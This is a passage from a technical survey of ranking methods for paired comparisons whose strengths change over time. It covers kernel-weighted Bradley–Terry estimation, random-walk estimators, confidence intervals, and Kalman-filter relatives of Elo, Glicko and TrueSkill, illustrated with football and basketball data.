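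$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{NTh}}.$$

For tracking error, recall the assumption that no win probability changes faster than some constant rate $L$. Every outcome in the window then comes from a probability within $Lh$ of the current one, so the error in the scores is at most of order $h$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{NTh}}+h .$$

The first term falls as $h$ grows and the second rises, so the sum is close to its smallest value where they are equal. Squaring both terms and solving for $h$ gives

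$$h^3=\frac{\log N}{NT},\qquad h=\left(\frac{\log N}{NT}\right)^{1/3},$$

and the error at this bandwidth is of the same order. Bong and colleagues prove a bound of this form, up to constants and an extra term for uneven schedules.

If the scores never change, there is no tracking error, so the window can cover the whole period and the error is of order $\sqrt{\log N/(NT)}$. Karlé and Tyagi cite results that no method can improve on the square-root rate in the static case. According to Fang and colleagues, Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that even the largest error among the static scores vanishes as the number of items grows, if every pair has been compared. Later researchers extended this to random schedules with barely enough comparisons to connect the items.

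With 50 items and 50 dates, and ignoring constants, the cube-root formula gives an error of 0.12 for drifting scores, and the square-root formula gives 0.04 for constant scores. Halving the error takes eight times as many dates if the scores drift and four times as many if they are constant. Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many dates if they drift and 100 times as many if they are constant.

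Karlé and Tyagi derive the same slower rate in $T$ for a different estimator, which averages outcomes over a window and then uses a Markov chain. They note that this rate matches the classical one for estimating a function with a bounded slope. In their simulations with 100 dates, the most accurate window extended about 22 dates on either side, close to the theoretical value of $T^{2/3}$.

The constants in these formulas depend heavily on how one-sided the games are. Raising a win probability from 50% to 52% increases the score difference by 0.08, but raising it from 95% to 97% increases it by 0.53. The same rate of change in probabilities can therefore cause much more tracking error in the scores of a dominant item.

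### A worked example at the latest date

Suppose two items are compared 1,000 times, at evenly spaced dates, and the first item's chance of winning rises linearly from 0.5 to 0.8. An analyst estimates its final chance of winning as the share of comparisons it won in the last fraction $h$ of the period.

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University bound the bias of a kernel average by $Lh$ and its variance by $\sigma^2/(nh)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one observation. In this example the bias has an exact value. The probability rises by $0.3h$ within the window, so its average over the window is $0.15h$ below the final value. Each outcome has a variance of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ at the end, and using this figure throughout gives a mean squared error of

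$$(0.15h)^2+\frac{0.16}{1000h}.$$

The derivative is zero when $h^3=0.16/(2\times 0.15^2\times 1000)$, so the best window is about 0.15 of the period. The errors for several windows are:

| Window | Games used | Tracking error | Learning error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
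| 0.40 | 400 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.063 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.013 | 0.151 |

The best estimate uses only 150 of the 1,000 games. Using all of them gives an average win rate near 0.65, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.62, when the true difference is 1.39. The usual standard error, under 0.02, does not account for this bias.

With ten times as many games, the best window shrinks to 0.07 and the error falls from 0.040 to 0.018, a factor of about 2.15. If the probability had been constant, the same increase would have reduced the error by a factor of 3.16. Pooling all the games still gives an error of 0.15.

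The latest date is the hardest to estimate here because there are no later games to offset the error from earlier ones. At the middle of the period, the analyst can use games from both sides. The earlier games give estimates that are too low and the later games give estimates that are too high by the same amounts, so the tracking error cancels, and pooling all the games gives the right answer of 0.65 with a standard error of about 0.015.

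One remedy is to fit a straight line to the outcomes and use its value at the end. With all 1,000 games and the same variance as before, this would give a standard error of about 0.025 and no tracking error, which is better than the best window. But it works this well only because the true trend is a straight line. A line fitted to the whole period would miss a rise that began last month. Fitting the line to a short window instead gives twice the standard error of a simple average over the same window.

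### Uneven schedules and the wrong model

The bound of Bong and colleagues has another term, which measures how unevenly the games near time $t$ are spread over the pairs. Karlé and Tyagi describe this term as small when all teams play the same number of games at all times. Because it is added to the cube-root term, the theorem does not guarantee that the error vanishes unless the unevenness does too.

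If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this requirement is stricter than necessary. In a window so narrow that the scores barely move, the weighted likelihood is largest near the true scores for any mix of pairs that connects all the items. For the static model, Han and colleagues bound the error in each score difference under any fixed schedule, without requiring the items to have similar numbers of games. An uneven schedule makes the estimates of some differences less precise, particularly between items linked by few chains of games, but more data still reduce the error.

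A wide window is more dangerous because drift and an uneven schedule can combine to reverse a ranking, as they did for A and C. Narrowing the window does not necessarily help, since fewer pairs meet within it. In that example, a window covering only time 1 contains no games involving C. Karlé and Tyagi also point out that the theorem does not specify how the schedule term depends on the bandwidth. The cube-root formula may therefore not give the best bandwidth when the schedule is uneven.

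The schedule matters even more when the model is wrong. No scores can then reproduce all the win probabilities, so Bong and colleagues aim instead for the scores that come closest:

$$\beta^*(t)=\underset{\beta:\,\sum_i\beta_i=0}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}(t)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}\big).$$

These scores, called the *projection* of the true probabilities, minimize the expected log loss for a game at time $t$ between two items drawn at random. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that each item's average win probability against the others is the same under the projection as under the true probabilities. The projection therefore ranks items by how often they would beat a random opponent, which is a sensible target even when the scores cannot match every pair's true probability.

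But the projection weights every pair equally, while the data weight each pair by how often it meets. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, all year. The three projected scores are equal, and if the pairs meet equally often in spring, the estimated scores will be equal too. If A and C stop meeting in autumn, the model can fit the remaining games perfectly by placing A 1 above B and B 1 above C. A plot of the estimates would show A rising and C falling, although no win probability had changed.

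### What the simulations measure

In the simulation described earlier, with 50 items and 50 dates, the win probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model. The kernel estimator's average rank error was 2.29 positions, against 3.75 for separate fits at each date. When Bong and colleagues simulated win probabilities that did not follow the model, the errors rose to 5.48 and 10.70, respectively. They repeated each simulation 20 times.

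When the model is correct, the errors of the separate fits are almost entirely estimation noise, so the improvement over them shows how much noise pooling comparisons from nearby dates can remove. The simulations do not measure the bias from pooling comparisons across all dates.

The kernel estimator hardly improved predictions of individual outcomes in either simulation. Each item plays 49 games per date, so a separate fit for each date estimates the difference between two evenly matched items with a standard error of about 0.4. An error of that size adds only about 0.02 to the expected log loss, which is 0.69 for evenly matched items even with exact scores. But errors of 0.4 can easily change the order of 50 closely spaced items, so smoothing helps more with ranking items than with forecasting the next game.

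Karlé and Tyagi later ran the kernel estimator on simulations with 100 and 400 items and between 10 and 150 dates. Its error fell as the number of dates grew. It was about as accurate as their own method but slower, taking about 40 seconds with 100 items and 100 dates, compared with 7 for theirs.

They set the bandwidth to $T^{-3/4}$, as Bong and colleagues did in their synthetic experiments. This bandwidth shrinks much faster than the one from the cube-root formula. For 50 dates it is 0.05, less than half the 0.12 above. By the formula for learning error, the error then falls only like $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many dates. This bandwidth may do little harm in simulations where every item plays many games per date, but it is a poor choice for sparse data.

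### American football and Elo

Real schedules are much sparser. Each NFL season that Bong and colleagues analysed had 256 games and 496 possible pairs of teams, so at least 240 pairs never met. According to Karlé and Tyagi, the theory assumes that every pair meets at least once, so it does not strictly cover these data.

The formula can still suggest roughly what to expect. Each team plays only 16 games regardless of the league's size, so 16 replaces $NT$. The cube root of $\log(32)/16$ is about 0.6. Ignoring constants, the window should therefore cover more than half the season, and the scores may still be off by about 0.6, which is the difference between an even game and a 65% chance of winning.

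The teams' true strengths are unknown, so Bong and colleagues compared their rankings with Elo ratings. The two top-ten lists shared 8 teams in 2011, 8 in 2012, 9 in 2013, 6 in 2014 and all 10 in 2015. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 32 teams would share about three.

Elo ratings are a useful benchmark, but they are not the teams' true strengths. *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!* (Paine, 2015) explains that FiveThirtyEight's ratings use the margin of victory and location of each game, and that each team starts a season with its previous rating, moved one-third of the way back to the league average. The kernel estimator uses only wins and losses from the current season. The two rankings could therefore differ because Elo uses more information, or because last season's results still influence its ratings. Agreement between them is not independent confirmation, since both methods use the same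 wins and losses.

Elo has a similar trade-off. A constant called $K$, which FiveThirtyEight sets to 20 for the NFL, controls how much each game changes the ratings. A larger $K$ makes the ratings fluctuate more from game to game, and a smaller one makes them slower to reflect real changes.

Karlé and Tyagi repeated the comparison and reported much weaker agreement. They measured it with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The kernel estimator's correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.16 over the five seasons.

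The 2015 correlation of −0.084 contradicts the paper's own top-ten lists. Both lists contain the same ten teams, so the rankings agree on all 220 pairs with one team in the top ten and one outside it. Within the top ten, they agree on 25 pairs and disagree on 20. Even if the rankings put the other 22 teams in exactly opposite orders, the correlation would be about −0.01. The published lists are better evidence than the correlations because they are easy to check and match the overlaps that Bong and colleagues found. But they give little evidence of how well the method orders the lower two-thirds of the league.

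### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

The cube-root formula does not give an actual bandwidth, because its constants depend on how fast the probabilities change, which is unknown in advance. The true scores are also unknown, so an analyst cannot choose the bandwidth that estimates them best. Bong and colleagues use *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which compares bandwidths by how well they predict games left out of the fit. For each bandwidth, the analyst removes one game, estimates the scores at its date from the remaining games, and computes the log loss for the removed game's result. The analyst repeats this for every game and picks the bandwidth with the lowest average loss.

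This requires one fit per game for every bandwidth considered. The 2019 study by Bong, Li and Shrotriya penalises changes in the scores between dates instead of using a kernel, but choosing the strength of its penalty requires just as many fits. It suggests leaving out only a random sample of games and starting each new fit from the scores fitted to the full data. For users who know the subject well, it also offers a simpler rule, which is to decide the largest plausible change in any item's rank over the whole period and smooth enough to stay within that limit.

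With few games, cross-validation can rule out a very bad bandwidth but cannot reliably pick the best among similar ones. Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 80% in every game, and one bandwidth predicts 80% while another predicts 76%. The better prediction lowers the expected log loss by less than 0.005 per game. Over a season of 256 games, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.006, so the worse bandwidth will often score better by chance. Predicting 65% instead of 80% would raise the expected log loss by 0.054 per game, and cross-validation would usually detect that difference over the season.

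Cross-validation also measures something slightly different from what an analyst usually wants to know, which is how accurate the estimate is for the present. Most of the games it leaves out have other games both before and after them, whereas the latest date has only earlier ones. In the example of 1,000 games, the window that performs best on average over all dates extends about 0.22 to either side. Using it at the latest date raises the error only from 0.040 to 0.043. But if the probability had been constant for most of the period and started rising near the end, cross-validation would favour a wide window that suits the long stable stretch and responds too slowly to the recent change.

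When outcomes are dependent, cross-validation tends to choose too narrow a window. If someone in an unusual mood judges several pairs on one day, those judgments resemble each other for reasons unrelated to any lasting change in preferences, so each one helps predict the others. Holding out all of that person's judgments for the day together would avoid this.

*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) proposes a rule for choosing a window when estimating at the latest date. The rule considers only windows that end at that date and picks the longest one that does not conflict with any shorter one. For each shorter window, it compares the long-window fit with the short-window fit by their average loss on the short window's data. It rejects the long window if the long-window fit is worse by more than a threshold that allows for random error.

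In the 1,000-game example, the item wins about 65% of all games and about 78% of the last 150. The gap is almost four standard errors of the shorter average, so any reasonable threshold would rule out pooling everything. Ignoring chance fluctuations, a threshold of one standard error would allow a window of about 0.36, with an error of 0.058, and a threshold of two would allow about 0.58, with an error of 0.088. Both windows shrink at the cube-root rate as data accumulate, and the analyst does not need to know how fast the probability is changing. The choice of threshold still matters, because even the stricter one gives an error almost 50% higher than the best possible 0.040.

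## Markov-chain estimators and confidence intervals for changing scores

Kernel-weighted maximum likelihood requires a new numerical optimisation at every date. Its error bounds also contain unknown constants, so they can't be used to compute confidence intervals. Markov-chain estimators replace the optimisation with a random walk among the items. They are faster and about as accurate, and the approximate distribution of their errors is known, so they can provide confidence intervals.

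### A random walk towards winners

Negahban, Oh and Shah devised the method, Rank Centrality, for scores that do not change. An imaginary walker stands on one item at a time and at each step picks one of the $N$ items at random. If the picked item won 60% of its games against the current one, the walker moves to it with probability 60% and otherwise stays. Strong items therefore get more visits, and under the Bradley–Terry model an item's long-run share of visits is proportional to its strength $\pi_i=e^{\beta_i}$.

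Suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. A beats B two-thirds of the time, so a walker on B moves to A with probability $\frac13\cdot\frac23=\frac29$, while a walker on A moves to B with probability $\frac19$. If the shares of visits are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, multiplying each share by the probability of a move gives the flow between each pair:

| Pair | Flow from stronger to weaker | Flow from weaker to stronger |
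|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/7 × 1/9 = 4/63 | 2/7 × 2/9 = 4/63 |
| A and C | 4/7 × 1/15 = 4/105 | 1/7 × 4/15 = 4/105 |
| B and C | 2/7 × 1/9 = 2/63 | 1/7 × 2/9 = 2/63 |

The flows in both directions are equal for every pair, a condition called *detailed balance*, so the shares stay the same from step to step. This holds for any strengths because the flow from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, which doesn't change when $i$ and $j$ are swapped.

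With real results, the flows between two items rarely match exactly, but the walk still has long-run shares at which the total flow into each item equals the total flow out. Ford's condition guarantees that these shares are unique and positive. If an item is undefeated, the walker can never leave it. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, suggest making the walker jump occasionally to a random item, for example on one step in 30 if there are 30 teams. An undefeated team then gets a finite score, but its lead depends on how often the walker jumps.

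### Two ways to add time

Karlé and Tyagi average each pair's results over the dates within $\delta$ steps of time $t$ and run the walk on these averages. Tian and colleagues use kernel weights instead. The two papers make different assumptions and reach different error rates:

| | Neighbourhood average | Kernel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Win probabilities change at a bounded rate | Strengths have three continuous derivatives |
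| Schedule | At each of $T$ dates, a random selection of pairs plays | Every pair meets at least $M$ times, at random times |
| Best window | $\delta$ of order $T^{2/3}$ | $h$ of order $(NM)^{-1/5}$ |
| Error at that window | $T^{-1/3}$ | $(NM)^{-2/5}$ |

Both papers also assume that no item is overwhelmingly stronger than another. The kernel version has a better rate because it makes a stronger smoothness assumption. A symmetric kernel cancels any straight-line trend around $t$, so only the curvature of the score paths causes tracking error, which is of order $h^2$ instead of $h$. Halving the estimation error takes about 5.7 times as many games, compared with 8 times at the cube-root rate. The cancellation works only inside the period, and at the latest date the tracking error is of order $h$ again.

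Karlé and Tyagi's method works as long as the games in the neighbourhood together connect all the items, even if some pairs never meet and no single date's games connect every item. Their theorem establishes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it is a poor guide to actual error sizes because its conditions are too strict for any real season. For 32 items, with the strongest four times as strong as the weakest, one condition allows win probabilities to change by at most about one part in six million within $\delta$ steps of $t$.

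Both methods compute a win share for each pair before the walk begins, so a pair that met once influences the walk as much as a pair that met fifty times. This equal weighting limits the distortion from an uneven schedule but adds noise. It does not correct the distortion from pairs that never met. In the earlier example where a static fit put C above A, the random walk would give the same reversed order.

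### Speed and accuracy

In Karlé and Tyagi's simulations, the random walk was as accurate as kernel-weighted maximum likelihood and much faster, taking 27 seconds instead of 252 with 400 items and 50 dates. The walk requires only the leading eigenvector of a matrix at each date. Ranking the items by their win rate in the same neighbourhood was only slightly less accurate, probably because the simulated schedules were random and gave every item similar opponents.

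For American football, Karlé and Tyagi chose $\delta$ by cross-validation on randomly selected games. Over the five seasons from 2011 to 2015, the walk's top-ten lists included 39 of the 50 teams on the Elo lists, and the maximum likelihood lists included 41. Yet they report that the walk's estimated strengths correlate much better with Elo ratings (0.28 to 0.52) than the maximum likelihood estimates do (−0.34 to 0.09). The negative correlations are hard to believe. The −0.34 is for 2013, when maximum likelihood and Elo shared nine of their top ten teams and both ranked Seattle first.

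Tian and colleagues also found that the two approaches were almost equally accurate in simulations, but the walk was faster, by a margin that grew with the number of items. A new result changes only two rows of the matrix, so a short formula can update the scores at time $t$ exactly. But with a Gaussian kernel, moving to a later $t$ changes the relative weights of all the games, so the analyst has to recompute the matrix.

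They then predicted 3,690 professional basketball games over three seasons, each from earlier games only, by picking the team with the higher score:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random walk, constant scores | 59.3% |
| Random walk, bandwidth of 0.1 seasons | 63.0% |
| Random walk, bandwidth of 1 season | 63.8% |
| Random walk, bandwidth of 1.5 seasons | 61.7% |
| Weighted maximum likelihood, bandwidth of 1 season | 63.6% |
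| Elo | 63.6% |

Letting the scores change over time added about 170 correct predictions. The paper also presents the random walk as more accurate than Elo, but the difference is ten games, and the one-season bandwidth was the best of four tried on the same games.

### Confidence intervals at one date

Tian and colleagues' main theoretical advance is a proof of *asymptotic normality*. With many items and many games per pair near $t$, an item's estimated strength approximately follows a normal distribution whose variance has a known formula. They noted in 2023 that nobody had such a result for maximum likelihood with time-varying scores. Even in the static case, sparse schedules make such proofs difficult. Fang and colleagues describe a 2023 theorem that covers schedules barely dense enough to connect the items but requires at least $(N\log N)^2$ games between any two items that meet, or about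 12,000 for $N=32$ teams.

If the items are about equally strong, Tian and colleagues' formula gives an estimated score a standard error of roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the effective number of games the item played near time $t$. For a Gaussian kernel, $n\approx (N-1)Mh/0.28$, where $N$ is the number of items, $M$ is the number of games per pair, and $h$ is the bandwidth as a fraction of the whole period. With 30 teams, 50 games per pair and a bandwidth of a tenth of the period, $n$ is about 514 and the standard error is about 0.088.

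The errors of different items are nearly independent when $N$ is large, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is $\sqrt2\times0.088\approx0.125$. If the estimated difference is 0.30, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, which corresponds to a 51% to 63% chance that the team with the higher estimated score wins. The interval excludes zero, so the difference at time $t$ is significant at the 5% level. Lu, Shi and colleagues, in *Tests on Dynamic Ranking*, develop tests for score functions and ranks in the same model. Bayesian models express this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the scores.

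Tian and colleagues computed confidence intervals for basketball teams at the end of the 2017–18 season. They gave the Warriors a 51% chance of beating the Rockets, with an interval from 46% to 57%, so the data don't show which team was stronger. They gave the Knicks a 13% chance against the Rockets, with an interval from 1% to 25%. The Knicks' interval looks wrong when compared with the Warriors'. By the paper's variance formula, both score differences should be about equally precise, and the same error in a score difference changes a probability near 13% less than half as much as it changes one near 50%. The Knicks' interval should therefore be less than half as wide as the Warriors', but it is more than twice as wide.

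### Intervals with the wrong centre

The normal distribution in the theorem is centred on the true strength plus a bias proportional to $h^2$. The bias depends on the unknown curvature of the win probabilities at time $t$. Ignoring this bias shifts the centre of a confidence interval but leaves its width correct. Tian and colleagues left the bias out of their basketball intervals.

In the earlier example of 1,000 games, a nominal 95% interval from the best window would contain the true final probability about 89% of the time. An interval from the last 40% of the games, where the tracking error was three times the learning error, would contain it only 15% of the time. More data would not fix this if the analyst always picks the window with the smallest total error, because the two errors then shrink together.

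The usual remedy is *undersmoothing*, using a narrower window than the most accurate one so that the bias becomes negligible next to the standard error. In a simulation with 100 items and 200 games per pair, Tian and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.01, while their formula for the most accurate bandwidth gives 0.14, ignoring constants. The estimates closely followed the predicted normal distribution, but the intervals are almost four times as wide as they would be at 0.14.

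### One date or the whole path

These intervals are valid for one date chosen in advance. If an analyst plots 95% intervals along a whole score curve, the true curve will fall outside them somewhere much more often than 5% of the time. With ten dates far enough apart to share almost no games, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%. Bong and colleagues proved an error bound for all dates at once, and Karlé and Tyagi sketch how to get one for the random walk, but both bounds involve unknown constants, so neither gives a usable confidence band.

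Comparing many items causes the same problem. Thirty teams form 435 pairs, so if all the teams were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would find about 22 differences on average. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) corrects for this where scores depend on the prompt instead of the date. It widens the intervals for score differences so that all of them contain the true differences at once with the stated probability, and treats the order of two models as unresolved if the interval for their difference contains zero. The correction covers all pairs at one value of the prompt's features, so the equivalent for dated comparisons would cover all pairs at one date.

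*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) turns such intervals into a range of possible ranks for each model, but assumes the scores stay constant. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (2024) combines kernel weights with the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeating the analysis on randomly perturbed data. Its scores vary with context, not time.

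### Grouping items with similar paths

An analyst who cannot tell many items apart may prefer to rank groups. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* groups items whose scores follow similar paths over a whole period. Grouping by average score would instead put an improving player together with a declining one.

The method starts from the kernel-weighted random walk, which gives an initial curve $\tilde\pi_i$ for each item, and puts the items in order. It then looks for new curves that minimise

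$$\frac12\int\lVert \pi(t)-P(t)^{\top}\pi(t)\rVert^2\,dt+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{\lVert\pi_i-\pi_{i+1}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\pi_i-\tilde\pi_{i+1}\rVert},$$

where $P(t)$ holds the walker's probabilities of moving. The first term is zero if the curves are exactly the long-run shares of visits. The second is a penalty on the distance between the curves of neighbouring items, and it is heaviest for items whose initial curves were close together. It makes some neighbouring curves coincide exactly, and those items form a group. A final step treats each group as a single item and runs the walk again.

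The paper proves that the chance of finding the correct groups approaches 1 as the data grow, if the differences between groups are much larger than the estimation error and the differences within groups are tiny. It also proves that the groups' estimated strengths are asymptotically normal. With 30 teams pooled into three equal groups, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about three times smaller than for two individual teams. But the confidence intervals are calculated as if the estimated groups were correct, so they are too narrow if the method has merged teams that really differ.

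In simulations with 20 items in three groups whose scores crossed over time, the method's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.76 for the ungrouped random walk. A static grouping method failed to separate 36% of the pairs that belonged to different groups. The simulated items within a group were almost identical, which is the ideal case for this method.

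The paper also looks for dates when the groups changed. It found two in five seasons of professional basketball, at the 2015–16 trade deadline and at the end of the 2016–17 season. The Warriors and the Spurs formed the top two groups before the first change, and the Spurs had dropped out of the top groups after the second. The paper supports these groups by showing that teams in the same group have visibly similar win rates, which is weaker evidence than accurate predictions of new games would be.

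### Least squares on score differences

Some comparisons record a margin as well as a winner, such as a goal difference. Araya, Karlé and Tyagi (2022), in *Dynamic Ranking and Translation Synchronization*, treat each observation $y_{ij}(t)$ as the score difference $D_{ij}(t)=\beta_i(t)-\beta_j(t)$ plus noise. They estimate all the dates together by minimising

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{(i,j)}\big(y_{ij}(t)-D_{ij}(t)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}\big(D_{ij}(t+1)-D_{ij}(t)\big)^2,$$

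where the first sum includes only the pairs compared at each date. A larger $\lambda$ gives smoother curves, like a wider bandwidth. Their other estimator fits each date separately by least squares and then keeps only the slowest waves in the resulting curves.

Wins and losses must first be converted to log-odds. If $i$ won four of five games against $j$ at one date, the observation is $\log(4/1)\approx1.39$, but if it won all five, the observation is infinite. For a pair with a true win probability of 73%, one item wins all five games about a fifth of the time. The conversion also adds some bias when the logarithm is finite. The method therefore suits margins, or many games per pair at each date, better than sparse wins and losses.

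The wave method's smoothness assumption limits only the sum of squared changes in the score differences, so it allows an occasional jump, such as one caused by an injury. When scores change smoothly, its root-mean-square error is of order $T^{-1/3}$, the same order as for the neighbourhood average. If the scores jump by a fixed amount, the guarantee weakens to $T^{-1/6}$, and halving the error can take 64 times as many dates. These errors are averages over all dates, so the estimate for the latest date could be much worse. The proofs also require the comparisons at every date to connect all the items, although in simulations the error still fell when they did not. Araya and colleagues report that using information from other dates improved the estimates for Netflix film ratings and for 18 seasons of English Premier League football.

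## Modelling the drift as a random process: filters and smoothers

A penalty on squared changes, like the one in the least-squares method of Araya, Karlé and Tyagi, can also express a probability model of how scores move. Suppose the scores follow the random walk introduced earlier, with normally distributed steps of variance $q$ between periods. Up to a constant, the log-density of a step of size $u$ is $-u^2/(2q)$. The most probable score paths, given the results, are then the ones that maximise

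$$\sum_{m}\log\sigma\big(\beta_{w_m}(t_m)-\beta_{l_m}(t_m)\big)-\frac{1}{2q}\sum_i\sum_t\big(\beta_i(t+1)-\beta_i(t)\big)^2,$$

where $t_m$ is the date of comparison $m$. A prior distribution for the starting scores adds one more term. A small $q$ gives nearly flat curves, and a large $q$ lets them follow recent results.

This is a state-space model whose hidden state is the list of scores at time $t$. The model specifies every probability, so it gives a distribution for each score at each date as well as a best curve. A *filter* computes this distribution at time $t$ from results up to $t$, and a *smoother* also uses later results.

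### Predicting and updating

A filter summarises the evidence about item $i$ with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $v_i$. When a period passes without a game, the *predict* step leaves the mean unchanged and raises the variance to $\bar v_i=v_i+q$.

The *update* step revises the estimates using a new comparison result. A normal distribution multiplied by a logistic curve is not normal, so the filter needs an approximation. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (Szczecinski and Tihon, 2021) replaces the log-likelihood with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at the current means. The Kalman filter is the standard method for tracking a hidden state from normally distributed measurements.

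Suppose $i$ beats $j$. Before the game, the score difference $d=\beta_i-\beta_j$ has mean $m=\mu_i-\mu_j$ and variance $\omega=\bar v_i+\bar v_j$. Let $p=\sigma(m)$ be the predicted chance of this result and $h=p(1-p)$. At $d=m$, the function $\log\sigma(d)$ has slope $1-p$ and second derivative $-h$. Near $m$, the log-density of $d$ after the game is therefore approximately

$$(1-p)(d-m)-\frac{h}{2}(d-m)^2-\frac{1}{2\omega}(d-m)^2.$$

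Its maximum is at $d-m=\omega(1-p)/(1+h\omega)$. The two items share this change in proportion to their variances:

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\frac{\bar v_i(1-p)}{1+h\omega},\qquad \mu_j\leftarrow\mu_j-\frac{\bar v_j(1-p)}{1+h\omega},\qquad v_i\leftarrow\bar v_i\left(1-\frac{h\,\bar v_i}{1+h\omega}\right),$$

and $v_j$ changes in the same way as $v_i$.

For example, if the means are equal and both variances are 0.5, then $p=0.5$, $h=0.25$ and $\omega=1$. The winner rises by $0.5\times0.5/1.25=0.2$ and the loser falls by 0.2. Each variance drops to $0.5\times(1-0.125/1.25)=0.45$. With the exact distribution, the scores would move by 0.207 and the variances would drop to 0.457, so the parabola is a good approximation here.

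A surprising result moves the scores further. If the winner had started 2 below the loser, it would have gained 0.40, but if it had started 2 above, it would have gained only 0.05. Uncertain scores also move more than well-known ones. With equal means again, if the winner had variance 0.9 and the loser 0.1, the winner would gain 0.36 and the loser would fall by only 0.04.

The game also leaves the two scores correlated, with a covariance of 0.05 in the first example. If the loser later turns out to be strong, the win becomes stronger evidence that the winner is strong too. A full Kalman filter stores the covariance of every pair, so one game can change the scores of players who were not in it. With 10,000 players, it stores about 50 million covariances.

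Most rating systems drop the correlations between players. In simulations with 20 players, Szczecinski and Tihon found that this hardly affected the predictions. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* ran a similar test on 6,382 basketball games, using points margins, which allow an exact calculation. The average log loss was the same to four decimal places with and without the correlations between teams.

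### How the drift variance sets the step size

Each game lowers the variance, and each new period raises it by $q$. For an item that plays once per period, against evenly matched opponents with the same variance, the two changes balance when

$$q=\frac{\bar v^2}{4+2\bar v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar v=q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}.$$

With $q=0.05$ this gives $\bar v=0.5$, as in the example. A game cuts the variance to 0.45, and the next random step restores it to 0.5. Other values of $q$ give:

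| Drift variance $q$ | Variance before each game | Gain from beating an equal | Games until a result's influence halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 139 |
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.095 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 7 |

The step size grows roughly with the square root of $q$. Each new game reduces the influence of all earlier results by about the same percentage (10% for $q=0.05$), so their influence decays roughly exponentially. Lowering $q$ makes the filter average over more games, which reduces learning error but increases tracking error.

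With $q=0$ the variance keeps falling, roughly as $4/n$ after $n$ games. After 100 games, beating an equal raises a player's estimated rating by only about 0.02, so a player who improves at that point will stay underrated for a long time.

### Revising the past

A smoother starts from the filter's last estimates and works backwards. Let $\mu_t$ and $v_t$ be the filter's mean and variance after the games at time $t$, and mark the smoothed values with a star. Then

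$$\mu^*_t=\mu_t+C\,(\mu^*_{t+1}-\mu_t),\qquad v^*_t=v_t+C^2\,(v^*_{t+1}-v_t-q),\qquad C=\frac{v_t}{v_t+q}.$$

With $v_t=0.45$ and $q=0.05$, $C$ is 0.9. If the filtered score is 0.5 and the smoothed score one period later is 1.0, the revised estimate is 0.95. In the middle of a long record, the smoothed variance settles at 0.24, about half the filter's 0.45. At the last date, the filtered and smoothed estimates are the same, so smoothing does not improve the current ranking.

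Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, illustrate the difference between filtering and smoothing with Argentina's matches at the 2022 football World Cup. Argentina lost to low-ranked Saudi Arabia but went on to win the tournament. The filtered rating fell sharply after the defeat, while the smoothed rating reacted much less to individual results. They recommend smoothing for judging the past, such as a club's form under successive managers. A fair test of forecasts must use filtered ratings, because smoothed ratings already incorporate the results being predicted.

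### Elo, Glicko and their relatives

Elo ratings keep only the means. After each game, a rating moves by $K$ times the gap between the result and its predicted probability. Szczecinski and Tihon show that this follows from the update above if we fix all variances at one value and drop the denominator $1+h\omega$. The result is a gradient step on the log-likelihood of the latest game.

The constant $K$ therefore implies a rate of drift. On the usual chess scale, where one unit of score is about 174 Elo points, $K=20$ gives the same updates as the steady-state filter above with random steps of about 10 points per game, and $K=40$ corresponds to steps of about 21 points. But Elo doesn't track uncertainty, so a player returning after five years gains or loses no more per game than one who played yesterday, unless the organisers change $K$ by hand.

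Glicko fixes this by storing a variance for each player, which grows with the time since the player's last games. Glickman (1999) designed the method in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* for populations of tens of thousands of players, and the update needs no iteration. Glicko ignores correlations between players and allows for uncertainty about the opponent by flattening the logistic curve. In the worked example, it would raise the winner's estimate by 0.21 and reduce the variance to 0.451. Szczecinski and Tihon found its predictions practically indistinguishable from those of their own filter.

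TrueSkill, a 2006 system for online games, uses Thurstone's normal curve. With that curve, the mean and variance of each score after a game have exact formulas, and a normal distribution with those values replaces the true one. TrueSkill processes games once, in order. TrueSkill Through Time, from 2008, adds a backward pass, so that later results revise earlier scores. (Duffield and colleagues describe the original TrueSkill as static, but Szczecinski and Tihon's version adds variance between games.)

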